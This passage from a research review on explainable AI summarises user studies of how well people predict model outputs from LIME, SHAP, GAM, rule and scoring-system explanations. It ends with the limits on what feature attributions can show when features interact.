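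In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then reviewed the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. The new cases had no explanations, because some explanations would have revealed the answer. In the counterfactual test, students predicted the model's output for altered cases, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. The researchers chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, which kept students from succeeding just by working out the true answer.

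The study compared five types of explanation. LIME, the only purely additive one, listed five features with their weights and a baseline. Anchor gave a rule under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. Decision Boundary changed the case step by step until the prediction flipped. Prototype showed a similar known case and the features that made it similar. Composite combined the other four.

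LIME raised accuracy on the census data from an average of 70.7 per cent to about 82 per cent when Hase and Bansal pooled the forward and counterfactual tests. When they separated the tests and pooled the two kinds of data, LIME added 5.7 points in forward simulation and 5.3 in counterfactual simulation, but either gain could be due to chance. With film reviews, LIME added only 1 point, and no method clearly helped. Besides LIME's gain on the census data, the only clear gain in the study came from Prototype, which added 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation.

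Each result comes from only about four people, because the students took 39 tests spread over ten combinations of method and data. Even if no explanation helps, there is roughly a 13 per cent chance that at least one of ten comparisons would give a result as strong as LIME's. Practice could also account for some of the gain, since no group took the tests twice without explanations. It probably doesn't account for much, because students who saw Prototype or Composite explanations of the census data had the same practice and improved by less than 2 points.

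A student could add up an explanation's weights correctly and still predict the model's answer wrongly, as one film review shows. LIME gave the sentence a baseline of 0.91 towards "positive" and listed five words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04. Removing all five would still leave 0.91, which implied that changing these words would matter little. But when three of them, including "bittersweet", were replaced, the model's prediction flipped to negative. Students gave 13 answers to this item after seeing explanations of various types, and only 7 were right.

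### Predicting a review or changing it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested what 173 people recruited online had learned about models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed the model's answer for a review, then edited the review to make the model less confident in its answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. They could see the model's confidence change as they typed. During practice, some participants also saw highlights showing how much each word mattered, but nobody saw highlights in the test.

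Some participants worked with a linear model, which has one coefficient per word, and the others with BERT, a neural network that processes words in context. The explanations of BERT came from LIME, from integrated gradients (which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank text to the real one), or from a linear model trained to imitate BERT. The imitation agreed with BERT on 88 per cent of reviews. One group also saw the 20 words that counted most towards each answer in the imitation.

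| Model and explanation | Correct predictions | Average fall in confidence after edits in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, none | 53.1% | 5.9 points |
| Linear model, coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 points |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 points |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points |
| BERT, imitation's coefficients | 60.5% | 14.9 points |
| BERT, imitation's coefficients and word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 points |

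No explanation clearly improved prediction, even for the linear model, whose coefficients describe it completely. Some explanations did improve editing. The word lists had the largest effect. People who had seen them flipped BERT's answer in 32 per cent of test reviews, against 12 per cent for people who had seen no explanation. The linear model's coefficients helped a great deal while they were visible, but the gain in the test was only 3 points and of borderline significance.

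Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations between words and answers without grasping how all the words combine. Those few are enough for editing, since someone who knows that "my" counts towards "fake" can change "my husband and I" to "we" and expect the model to become less confident. But to predict the answer for a whole review, they would have to weigh "my" against dozens of other words, and they have never seen the coefficients for most of them.

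The edits also show that people paid attention to the highlights. With LIME, 57 per cent of people's first deletions were among the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing those highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation. LIME therefore seems to have failed here at least partly because it gave people poor information.

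### Choosing between two models

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave 796 online workers a task closer to an auditor's job. Workers saw bar charts explaining two models' predictions for the price of an Airbnb listing and chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings. The researchers had trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, then tested both in New York. Some workers saw SHAP contributions, others saw the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso regression), and a control group saw "placebo" charts with random weights.

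| Explanation | 19 numerical features | With eight more features, mostly categories |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% correct | 60.2% correct |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% correct | 46.7% correct |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% correct | 54.3% correct |
| SHAP | 52.6% correct | 69.5% correct |

Workers shown random charts may have scored 60.2 per cent because they could also see each model's error on the listing in front of them. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have given the right answer for five of the ten listings in the first version and six in the second, which almost exactly matches the placebo scores. Dinu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. Compared with the placebo, SHAP raised workers' scores by 9 points in the second version, while the ridge weights lowered them by more than 13.

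Part of the contrast may come from the models. In the second version, the two models behind the SHAP charts scored 0.65 and 0.29 for accuracy in New York, a large gap. In the first version, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so even a perfect reader would have found little difference between them. The experiment is good evidence that a real explanation can be worse than a meaningless one for some decisions. Nobody asked workers to predict either model's prices, so it doesn't show whether they could have.

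### Would a better reader have succeeded?

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations contain enough information for a task by training a small neural network to answer the same kinds of question that people answer in experiments. The network received each case and its explanation as a list of numbers and learned from examples with the right answers. If it still failed after many examples, the explanation probably didn't contain enough information.

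With LIME explanations, the program predicted the model's output on the census data with 94.2 per cent accuracy after 16 examples and 100 per cent after 100 examples. Chen and colleagues compare these results with the 82 per cent that Hase and Bansal's students reached with LIME. The two tests were very different, so the gap may not mean that the students wasted most of the information in the explanations.

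The program received a LIME explanation of every case it had to predict, including LIME's estimate of the model's output. The students saw no explanations of the new cases in forward simulation, and their 82 per cent also includes the counterfactual test. When the program received LIME's weights without the estimate, its accuracy after 16 examples fell to 86.3 per cent. It reached 82.3 per cent with no explanation, so the weights added 4 points. The students gained 11 points from LIME, although they started from a lower level. These results don't suggest that people were worse than the program at using the weights.

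They also show that a program's high score may have little to do with the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns of a similar problem in newer experiments, where the language models that replace human readers can bypass the explanation.

Chen and colleagues' own experiment offers a fairer comparison. They recruited 80 people online, divided them into four groups, and showed them the height, length and price of pieces of furniture. Three of the groups also saw a contribution or weight for each measurement. Everyone predicted whether the model's price for an item would rise if the item were longer. They practised on 15 items, with the right answers provided, and then judged 15 more without feedback. The program received the same numbers as the people, and the explanation stayed visible throughout.

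| Explanation | People after 15 examples | Program after 16 examples | Program after 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 52.5% | 64.9% |
| GAM contributions | 45.7% | 53.5% | 63.5% |
| None | 48.6% | 55.6% | 60.3% |

The main problem with SHAP and GAM contributions was missing information. Even with 1,000 examples, the program scored not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so people could not have answered reliably however careful they were.

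LIME did contain the answer, because a positive weight for length meant that a longer item would cost more. People only had to read the sign of one weight, with nothing to add up, yet they got nearly a third of the answers wrong. Scores varied widely, and Chen and colleagues believe that many people learned how to use LIME while others never did. This is good evidence that people can fail to use information that an explanation gives them.

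However, people may have failed to learn how to use the scores, rather than failed to read them. The instructions said only that a score represented the measurement's contribution to the price, so people had to work out for themselves how to use it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the neural network with another common kind of program, built from decision trees, the new program scored 48 per cent after 16 examples with LIME and 99.6 per cent after 64. On about the same number of examples, people did much better than one program and much worse than the other, so the size of the human shortfall depends on which program is used as the standard.

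In a pilot study, giving people fuller instructions about the scores didn't solve the problem. The instructions explained that a positive score meant the measurement's value contributed to a high price, but several people thought it meant that increasing the measurement would raise the price. Readers made the same mistake with SHAP charts of house prices. Some people in the pilot said they had followed the strategy "provided by the instructions", although the instructions contained no such strategy. People in the pilots also struggled when items had three or more features, so the final version used two.

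### When the explanation is exactly right

A real explanation may misdescribe the model, so when people predict the model wrongly, it is hard to tell whether the explanation or the reader is at fault. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the model and its explanations. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw wavy lines that a supposed AI sorted into Class A and Class B. Each line contained either a bump, which put it in Class A, or a dip, which put it in Class B. The bump or dip covered 15 per cent of the line's length and was hard to spot because the rest of the line wandered up and down by similar amounts.

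With every line, participants saw a heatmap that marked where the bump or dip was but not which of the two it was, so they still had to look at the line. For one group, the heatmap covered exactly the right region. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with that region. Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback.

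| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | .690 |
| 85% | .625 |
| 70% | .544 |
| 55% | .525 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of .500. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than with a perfect heatmap, but the difference between 100 and 85 per cent could be due to chance. Hardly anyone seems to have worked out the rule below 85 per cent, and no participant in the two lowest groups scored above .75.

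The 51 people shown perfect heatmaps averaged .690, but 23 of them scored .80 or more, while many of the others stayed near chance. All 51 had a correct explanation of every case, a simple rule to discover and 20 rounds of feedback. Some may never have connected the heatmap with the line beneath it. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, six of the 51 described only the highlighted areas and no feature of the line.

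One region decided each case, so participants never had to add anything or weigh evidence for one class against evidence for the other. The experiment tests whether people can work out why a highlighted feature matters, which is simpler than reading a full additive explanation, and many people failed. Baer and colleagues did not include a group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the shifted heatmaps were useless or did harm by drawing attention to the wrong place.

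### What people do with signed contributions

Experiments that record people's reasoning provide better evidence about adding. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's answers from five features. When the students saw signed contributions, they all weighed the bars on one side against those on the other, mostly by approximation. They often looked only at the largest bars and turned to the smaller ones when the result seemed close. One student counted instead, choosing Label 1 because "there is more blue".

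The researchers then tested 335 people online with models of wine quality, income and forest type. Some saw signed contributions from SHAP or LIME, some saw only the positive ones, and some saw no explanation. People predicted significantly better with signed contributions than without an explanation. People who had practised with explanations still did better than the others after the explanations disappeared.

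Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted mathematical models of several strategies to each person's answers. Excluding the 14 per cent of people whose answers looked random, adding best matched the answers of everyone who could see signed contributions. When people could no longer see the contributions, only 32 to 65 per cent, depending on the data, still seemed to add from memory. The rest relied on a few features they thought mattered in general. This may help explain why Hase and Bansal's students, who had to predict new cases from memory, gained so little in forward simulation.

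The finding that everyone added is somewhat uncertain, because the list of strategies did not include averaging or counting signs as separate options, and both often give the same yes-or-no answer as adding. Bin Rawshan and colleagues therefore show that people use the contributions on both sides, which is enough for many predictions, but they do not show that people get the total right.

People are just as approximate with coefficients. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a companion study by the same team, found that some students multiplied each value by its coefficient and roughly added the results. Others noted only whether a coefficient was positive or negative and whether the value looked high or low. In the main experiment, with 340 people, the rough calculation was less accurate than this more intuitive method when the numbers were large.

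### Why the results differ

**The type of data** affects how much of what readers learn from one case they can apply to the next. Every person in the census data has an age and an education, so 16 explanations show the same features repeatedly. Words rarely repeat this way. Sixteen LIME explanations with five words each cover at most 80 words, and the next review may contain none of them. This would explain LIME's gain of 11 points on the census data and 1 point on film reviews, though both estimates are so imprecise that the true effects may be similar. It would also explain the success of Arora and colleagues' word lists, which people could apply to any review.

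How much additive explanations help also depends on how linear the model's behaviour is. In *Rules or Weights?*, coefficients helped most with wine quality, where the features had roughly linear effects. For mushrooms, where the effects were less linear, people did better with a decision tree. A linear explanation only approximates such a model, so even a person who reads it perfectly will make mistakes.

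**Prior knowledge** can help people predict a model's output without an explanation. Most people already expect education to go with a higher income, so they have less to learn from an explanation of an income model. Few people know whether the word "my" suggests a fake hotel review, and Baer and colleagues designed their wavy lines so that nobody could have useful expectations about them. Accuracy without explanations was about 71 per cent for the census data and between 53 and 57 per cent for the hotel reviews. The tasks also differed in other ways, and none of these experiments varied prior knowledge alone. An auditor who knows the subject would probably predict an ordinary model better than these participants did, but might do worse with a model that breaks the usual pattern.

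People learn from feedback that a prediction was wrong, but not which contribution they misjudged. The people who edited hotel reviews saw the model's responses to about 225 texts on average, and explanations still didn't make them better at predicting its responses. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, every group got the same feedback, but average accuracy during practice rose clearly above chance only with perfect heatmaps. In the older research on learning from cues, people similarly gained more from being told how a task worked than from hearing the right answer after each case.

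Feedback is more useful when people can try something else straight away. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people were worse at changing a case to get a different answer than at predicting the answer. In Arora and colleagues' study, explanations helped people edit reviews but not predict the model's answers. The wine and mushroom task required a change to one feature that was large enough to flip the answer. To calculate that change from coefficients, a person has to divide the total's distance from zero by that feature's coefficient. One student worked out that with a total of 290 and a coefficient of 90, the feature had to change by a little over 3. In the preliminary sessions, people did this without seeing how the model responded. The people who edited hotel reviews could change a word, watch the model's confidence and try another, so they didn't need to know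 the total.

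## Which formats and kinds of practice improve prediction?

Waterfall and force plots show the same numbers as a bar chart, and readers did little better with them. Other researchers have changed what the explanation contains or which cases people practise on. Some of these changes improve prediction, though a few do so because the reader has to predict less of the model's behaviour.

### A rule for ordinary cases and an addition for unusual ones

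A single linear rule is easy to learn, but many models do not follow one. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) teaches people a rule for ordinary cases and then what to add to it for unusual ones. In its house-price example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the predicted price of an ordinary house. In a large house, each adds a further $51,000, for a total of $68,000. Three bathrooms therefore add $51,000 to the predicted price of an ordinary house and $204,000 to that of a large one.

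To find the dividing line, the method tries many thresholds on every feature, fits a linear rule to the cases on each side, and keeps the split with the smallest error. For the house prices, the best split was at 2,500 square feet of living area. The explanation then has this form:

$$\tilde{y} = \sum_r (w_r + s\,\Delta_r)\,x_r$$

Here xᵣ is the value of feature r, wᵣ is its base coefficient, and Δᵣ is its increment. The switch s is 1 for a large house and 0 otherwise. The method fits the base coefficients and increments together, with a penalty on the size of each increment. This pushes increments towards zero unless they make the explanation noticeably more accurate, so readers have fewer numbers to learn.

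Bo and colleagues tested the format on a model that predicts house prices from four features. The 160 participants had passed screening questions that another 336 people failed. One group learned a single rule for all houses, and another learned two unrelated rules, one for ordinary houses and one for large ones. A third group learned base coefficients and increments, and a fourth saw a separate LIME explanation for each house. For each of 30 houses, participants estimated the model's price from the features alone, estimated it again with the explanation, and then saw the model's actual price.

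| Average error in predicting the model's price | Single rule | Other three groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation on the screen | $270,100 | $172,600 |
| With the explanation on the screen | $145,100 | $66,000 |

The average house cost about $590,000, so these are large errors, but the three more detailed formats clearly beat the single rule. One reason is that the single rule described the model poorly. Its totals differed from the model's prices by $68,400 on average, compared with $53,800 for the incremental version, $48,500 for the two unrelated rules and $32,400 for LIME.

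The single rule's inaccuracy may not be the whole reason. About half of the test houses were large, and on such a mixture the rule's totals would miss by roughly $81,000. Participants missed by $145,100, so they would have done much better by copying the total on their screen. They may have noticed that the rule was often wrong and corrected it badly.

The increments themselves helped less than the split did. People who learned them predicted no better than people who learned two unrelated rules, but they were faster. The incremental and single-rule groups averaged 46.8 seconds per estimate, and the other two groups averaged 55.7 seconds. The groups recalled most coefficients about equally well, although Bo and colleagues had expected increments to be easier to remember. The exception was the fixed amount that starts the sum, which the incremental group recalled better than the single-rule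 and LIME groups.

Overall, people who practised with LIME predicted the model's prices as well as the incremental group, but they did worse on large houses. Everyone saw the model's price after each house, and no group practised without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much people learned from the prices alone.

A visible dividing line also shows readers when the ordinary rule stops applying, much like the red warning about apartments with too many bathrooms. However, the line covers only the exceptions that the method has found.

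### From one model to a related one

An auditor who has learned one model may have to examine a similar one next. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, extend the incremental idea to this situation. They write the new model's coefficients as a transformation of the old ones:

$$w_{\text{new}} = A\,w_{\text{old}} + b$$

If A leaves the coefficients unchanged and b adds to a few of them, this is the incremental format again. For two models that use the same features to predict different things, b is zero and A multiplies each coefficient by its own factor. If the models use different features, A can mix coefficients, for example to turn a coefficient for body mass index into separate coefficients for weight and height.

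One of their displays starts from a model of diabetes risk and explains a model of heart disease risk:

| Feature | Diabetes coefficient | Change | Heart disease coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.5 | 1.6 times bigger | 0.8 |
| High blood pressure | 5.8 | Similar | 5.8 |
| Chest pain | 8.6 | 1.8 times bigger | 15 |
| Average blood sugar | 15 | 5.1 times smaller, opposite direction | -3 |

Wang and colleagues write "5 times smaller" and "5 times bigger" rather than giving multipliers of 0.2 and 5. They worried that readers would see 0.2 as close to 1 and 5 as far from it, although both describe a fivefold difference. They also mark a change of sign in red.

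In the main experiment on related predictions, 400 people worked with either the two diseases or two kinds of air pollution. Everyone saw explanations for the first model. For the second, they saw either no explanation, the first model's explanation again, an independent explanation, or the first model's coefficients with the changes to them. In both settings, people who saw the changes were best at predicting the second explanation's output. They were also better with the first model, where the researchers had expected no difference. But their ratings of helpfulness were indistinguishable from those of people who saw the other explanations.

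These scores measure how well people predicted the output of the linear explanation, not of the AI model it approximates. The result is good evidence that people can learn one sum by relating it to another, and weaker evidence that they can then predict the second model.

Interviews with 16 students suggest why the comparison helps. Students who had no explanation of the second model tended to apply the first model's coefficients to it. Students who saw two independent explanations found it a burden to remember both. Some still preferred the independent explanations because they looked simpler.

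### Bars or curves

A linear rule also fails when a feature's effect is nonlinear. A GAM can show such an effect as a curve, but a dozen wavy curves on one page are hard to study. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) lets a designer set a limit on visual load and then choose which features to show as curves.

The researchers measure load in visual chunks. A curve has one chunk more than it has turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. The method produces many versions of the model by dropping the least informative features, turning nearly straight curves into straight lines and smoothing the rest. Each straight line becomes a bar whose length shows the coefficient. The designer can pick the most accurate version within the load limit. To set the load for each element, the researchers timed 305 people as they studied different versions. People took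 less time to study a bar than a graph of a straight line, so the final design uses bars.

The main experiment compared three explanations of house prices based on up to 12 features: a linear model drawn as bars, a full set of curves, and a COGAM mixture of the two. Participants studied the charts, tried to redraw them from memory, and then answered what-if questions with the charts back on screen. The questions were typically about how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another.

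People read the mixture as quickly as the bars and remembered it just as well. The full set of curves took longer to read and was harder to remember. But on the what-if questions, people made the largest errors with the bars, smaller ones with the mixture and the smallest with the full curves.

Readers using bars had to multiply the coefficient by the change in the feature. One participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math", and another found negative bars confusing. A reader using a curve can instead find the heights at the old and new values and subtract. Curves are therefore worth the extra reading time for auditors who mainly ask what-if questions with the chart in front of them.

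The participants were unusually good with charts, since only 398 of the 1,858 people who tried the study passed its chart-reading test. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users are not qualified to interpret such explanations well. The researchers also chose a mixture that was nearly as accurate as the full curves, which is not possible with every data set. With data on the strength of concrete, for example, simpler versions lost accuracy steadily.

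### Formats that explain less

A scoring system makes the arithmetic easier by restricting the model to small whole numbers. A hospital might give 2 points for age over 70, 1 point for an earlier admission and -1 for support at home, and treat anyone with 2 or more points as high risk. Ustun and Rudin developed a method in 2016 that builds medical scoring systems of this kind directly from data. The score is the model, so someone who can add the points can predict the model's output in every case.

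Scoring systems could plausibly help, since many people in the worksheet experiment by Slack and colleagues failed to work out a short weighted sum with decimals, and whole numbers would remove the hardest steps. But the experiment did not include a scoring system, so it does not show how much one would help. Bo and colleagues suggest using whole numbers for their own coefficients, but point out that this restriction limits what an explanation can express. If a hospital uses a scoring system only to explain a more complex model, the points also may not match the model's answers.

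If-then rules require no addition. For example, a rule might be that the model almost always predicts a low income when a person is under 25 and works part-time, whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published Anchors, the rule method that Hase and Bansal tested, in 2018 as an alternative to their own LIME. They reported that people predicted a model's behaviour with greater precision and less effort using such rules than using linear explanations.

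Precision counts only the predictions people make, and a rule doesn't apply to every case. Suppose a rule covers 30 per cent of cases and is right in 95 per cent of them, while a reader of LIME weights is right in 75 per cent of all cases. The rule is clearly better where it applies. But if its reader has to guess the remaining yes-or-no answers, total accuracy is 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 50, or 63.5 per cent, which is lower than the LIME reader's.

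This may partly explain why Anchors did not clearly help Hase and Bansal's students, who had to predict every case. A rule suits an auditor who wants to know how the model treats one group of applicants. It gives no information about applicants outside that group, where the fault the auditor is looking for may be.

Describing contributions in words can also leave out most of them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) studied small language models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method removed or changed parts of each passage to find which ones most influenced the answer. A fixed template then named the most influential sentence or word, without giving its contribution as a number.

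In this study, another language model, GPT-5-mini, made the predictions, and no people took part. It saw the target model's answer to one question and predicted the target model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions, across three target models and 1,204 pairs of questions.

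| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Sentence and word together | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| Most influential word | -1.1 to 0.6 points |
| Fluent rewriting of the selected evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
| Target model's own explanation, written after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Target model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 points |

A whole sentence helped far more than a single word, probably because a word means little without its context. Fluent writing did not make up for missing content. The step-by-step reasoning is not an additive explanation. Reasoning from one target model, Llama, added 24.0 points when the predictor had to predict Llama's answers and 18.2 points on average when it had to predict the other two models' answers, so much of what the reasoning supplied was information about the passage rather than about Llama.

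Hong and Roth also trained a small model to imitate the target models' answers. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation, so the advantage of whole sentences may depend on the test. The study mainly suggests hypotheses about human readers. An auditor may find it easier to read that the model "mainly relies on" one sentence than to read a heat map, but can't tell from that description the sign of the sentence's contribution or add it to other contributions.

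### Letting readers ask

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of explaining a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. One was a long static report, which gave every reader the same information in the same order. The other was a simple dialogue in which people clicked on prepared questions and read the answers in a chat window. Both formats contained the same explanations, including LIME contributions, rules from Anchors, changes that would reverse the prediction, and the effect of changing one feature at a time.

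Participants first guessed the model's answers for ten people without help. They then studied ten explained cases, each followed by a slightly altered case to predict. Finally, they predicted the answers for the original ten people again, without explanations. The two groups scored similarly at the start, but the dialogue group scored significantly higher at the end (p = 0.004). They did not feel they understood the model any better.

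Selection may have affected this result. The researchers recruited 200 people and analysed 107. To catch inattentive participants, they added a random feature, "Work Life Balance", and excluded people who used it to justify their final predictions. But people could also have used it because their format failed to teach them that it was irrelevant. If that happened more often with one format, excluding those people would distort the comparison.

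Within the dialogue group, people who asked more questions about particular features tended to understand the model better (correlation 0.51). The best performers often asked which features mattered most and then what would happen if one of them changed. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated these what-if answers as the least useful. More capable or motivated people may have asked more questions about features, so the correlation doesn't show that asking them improved understanding.

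Letting people interact with an explanation does not necessarily help them understand it. Bove's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, tested cards that used SHAP to show how each feature affected a car insurance price. Some of the 80 participants could sort the cards and see what the price would be with other values. This made them more satisfied but did not improve their answers about the explanation. Scores were 15.5 out of 22 with background information about the model and insurance and 14.3 without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The questions tested comprehension of the explanation, and participants did not have to predict a new price.

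### Choosing cases to practise on

Examples in which the model is right can't teach a reader how its answers differ from the truth. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested what happens when people also see the model's mistakes. Their 46 participants had technical backgrounds, but 34 had no experience with explanation tools. The model sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. The researchers renamed its five features F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about features such as crime rates.

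Participants studied three homes, one from each price class, with either LIME or SHAP explanations. They then predicted the model's answers for two homes that it had misclassified. Next, they saw explanations of more misclassified homes and of counterfactual examples, all close to the boundary between two classes, and answered the same questions again.

| Correct predictions of the model's answer | Before | After |
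|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20 of 48 | 31 of 48 |
| SHAP | 15 of 44 | 23 of 44 |

The researchers' broader score, which also counted answers to other questions about the features, improved for both methods, more clearly for LIME. Before seeing the extra examples, many SHAP users knew the home's true class but expected the model to classify it correctly.

People may have improved because they were thinking about the same test homes a second time. Every participant saw the extra examples, so there was no comparison group to rule this out. The study also changed the number and type of examples at the same time. Choosing cases near a boundary still makes sense, because they show which differences are enough to change the model's answer.

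A badly drawn chart can make a good example less useful. The SHAP charts changed scale from one home to the next, so a tiny contribution could produce a long bar, and several people misjudged its importance. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale. In the pilot study for the dialogue experiment, students struggled to remember numerical thresholds and to apply what they had learned to very different cases. Mindlin and colleagues switched to mostly categorical features and made each practice question a small variation on the case just explained. This made learning easier, but an auditor will also meet cases very different from those in the practice set.

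### Benefits and costs

| Format or practice | Reading task helped | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rule with increments | Predicting a new case | 160 people; beat a single rule, and matched two separate rules in less time | More numbers to learn, and only the exceptions that the method finds |
| Old coefficients with changes | Predicting a related explanation's output | 400 people; best of four conditions | Requires knowledge of the first model; success with the AI model itself is less certain |
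| Mixture of bars and curves | What-if questions | 398 people who passed a chart test; better than bars, worse than full curves | Drops features and smooths out detail |
| Scoring system | Adding, and predicting a new case | Indirect, from people's errors with decimal sums | Coarser model, or a looser match to a complex one |
| If-then rule | Predicting cases the rule covers | Higher precision than linear explanations in its developers' study; no clear gain when students had to predict every case | No information about other cases |
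| Most influential sentence | Predicting answers about the same text | A language model as predictor, with no human readers | No signs, amounts or total |
| Choice of questions | Predicting cases without explanations | 107 people analysed out of 200; better than a static report | Readers may skip the questions that matter |
| Mistakes and boundary cases | Predicting where the model errs | 46 people; scores rose on repeated test cases | Someone has to find suitable cases first |

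## When do feature effects really add up, and what does a reader miss when they do not?

Feature effects add up only if each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. If features interact, SHAP contributions still sum to the right total, but SHAP divides the joint effects among the individual features. The chart doesn't show which contributions include part of a joint effect, so a reader can add them all correctly and still misunderstand the model.

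### What the sum hides

*Can I trust you more?* (Tsang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "not" and "bad" in a model that rates how positive a sentence is. Together the two words usually make a sentence more positive, although "bad" alone makes it less positive. Suppose "not" alone scores -1, "bad" alone scores -3, and the two together score +2. The separate effects add up to -4, so the interaction contributes +6.

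Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show what SHAP does with that +6. They split the model into separate effects, pair effects, three-way effects and so on, and prove that each feature's contribution is

$$\phi_i = f_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

Here fᵢ is the feature's separate effect, fᵢⱼ its joint effect with one other feature, and fᵢⱼₖ its joint effect with two others. SHAP divides each joint effect equally among the features involved. If the baseline is a sentence with neither word, "not" gets -1 + 3 = +2 and "bad" gets -3 + 3 = 0.

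| Words in the sentence | Model's output | Output a reader would expect from subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | +2 | +2 |
| "not" only | -1 | +2 |
| "bad" only | -3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The chart shows a contribution of zero for "bad", but deleting the word lowers the output by 3 points. A model in which "not" always adds 2 and "bad" does nothing would produce the same chart. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual Shapley values can't show whether a model relies on separate effects or on complex interactions.

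Interactions can involve more than two features. Tsang and colleagues say that a group of features interacts when their joint effect can't be written as a sum of effects that each leave out at least one feature in the group. In *FINCH*, Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) describe what looks like a three-way interaction in a model of diabetes risk. Exercise was associated with a larger drop in predicted risk for women than for men, but among people with high blood pressure the drop disappeared for both sexes. A single bar for exercise can't show how the drop depends on sex and blood pressure.

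It is hard to say how often interactions matter in practice. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) reports interactions in about 71 per cent of the explanations in its benchmark. But the detection method also reported interactions in some purely additive models, so this figure may be too high.

### The impossibility theorem

The fever-and-cough example gave two models with the same SHAP chart and different answers to a what-if question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs exist for almost any what-if question about a sufficiently flexible kind of model. Their theorem has four conditions:

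- The explanation method is "complete". This is the property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, with the average output over a set of comparison cases as the baseline.
- The method is "linear". This doesn't mean that the model is linear. It means that if a model happens to add up one separate curve per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own curve.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and some comparison cases lie outside the range of changes in question. One training example outside that range is enough.
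- The family of possible models is rich enough to include any behaviour the auditor wants to test near the case, joined to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's score, and has only the contributions to go on. The auditor needs a rule for turning contributions into answers, such as "if income has a positive contribution, answer that the score would rise". Let p be the rule's lowest chance of a correct answer among models whose score rises with income near this applicant, and q its lowest chance among models whose score falls. The theorem then states that

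$$p + q \le 1$$

No rule based on the contributions can guarantee more than this limit. Tossing a coin reaches it, with p and q both at 0.5, and so does always answering "rise", with p at 1 and q at 0.

A model with only one feature shows why. The feature's contribution is the applicant's score minus the average score. If an applicant who earns $40,000 scores 60 and the average is 50, income contributes +10. Whether the score rises or falls with income near $40,000, someone could change the scores at much higher or lower incomes so that the average is 50 and the contribution is still +10. They could also leave the scores near $40,000 alone and change the others until the average was 70, which would make the contribution -10. The contribution therefore depends on the model's scores at distant incomes, which are irrelevant to the auditor's question.

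For flexible models in general, neither the sign of a feature's contribution nor a contribution of zero shows what changing the feature would do. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that medical researchers have nonetheless drawn conclusions from near-zero contributions. Researchers studying the eligibility rules for cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival.

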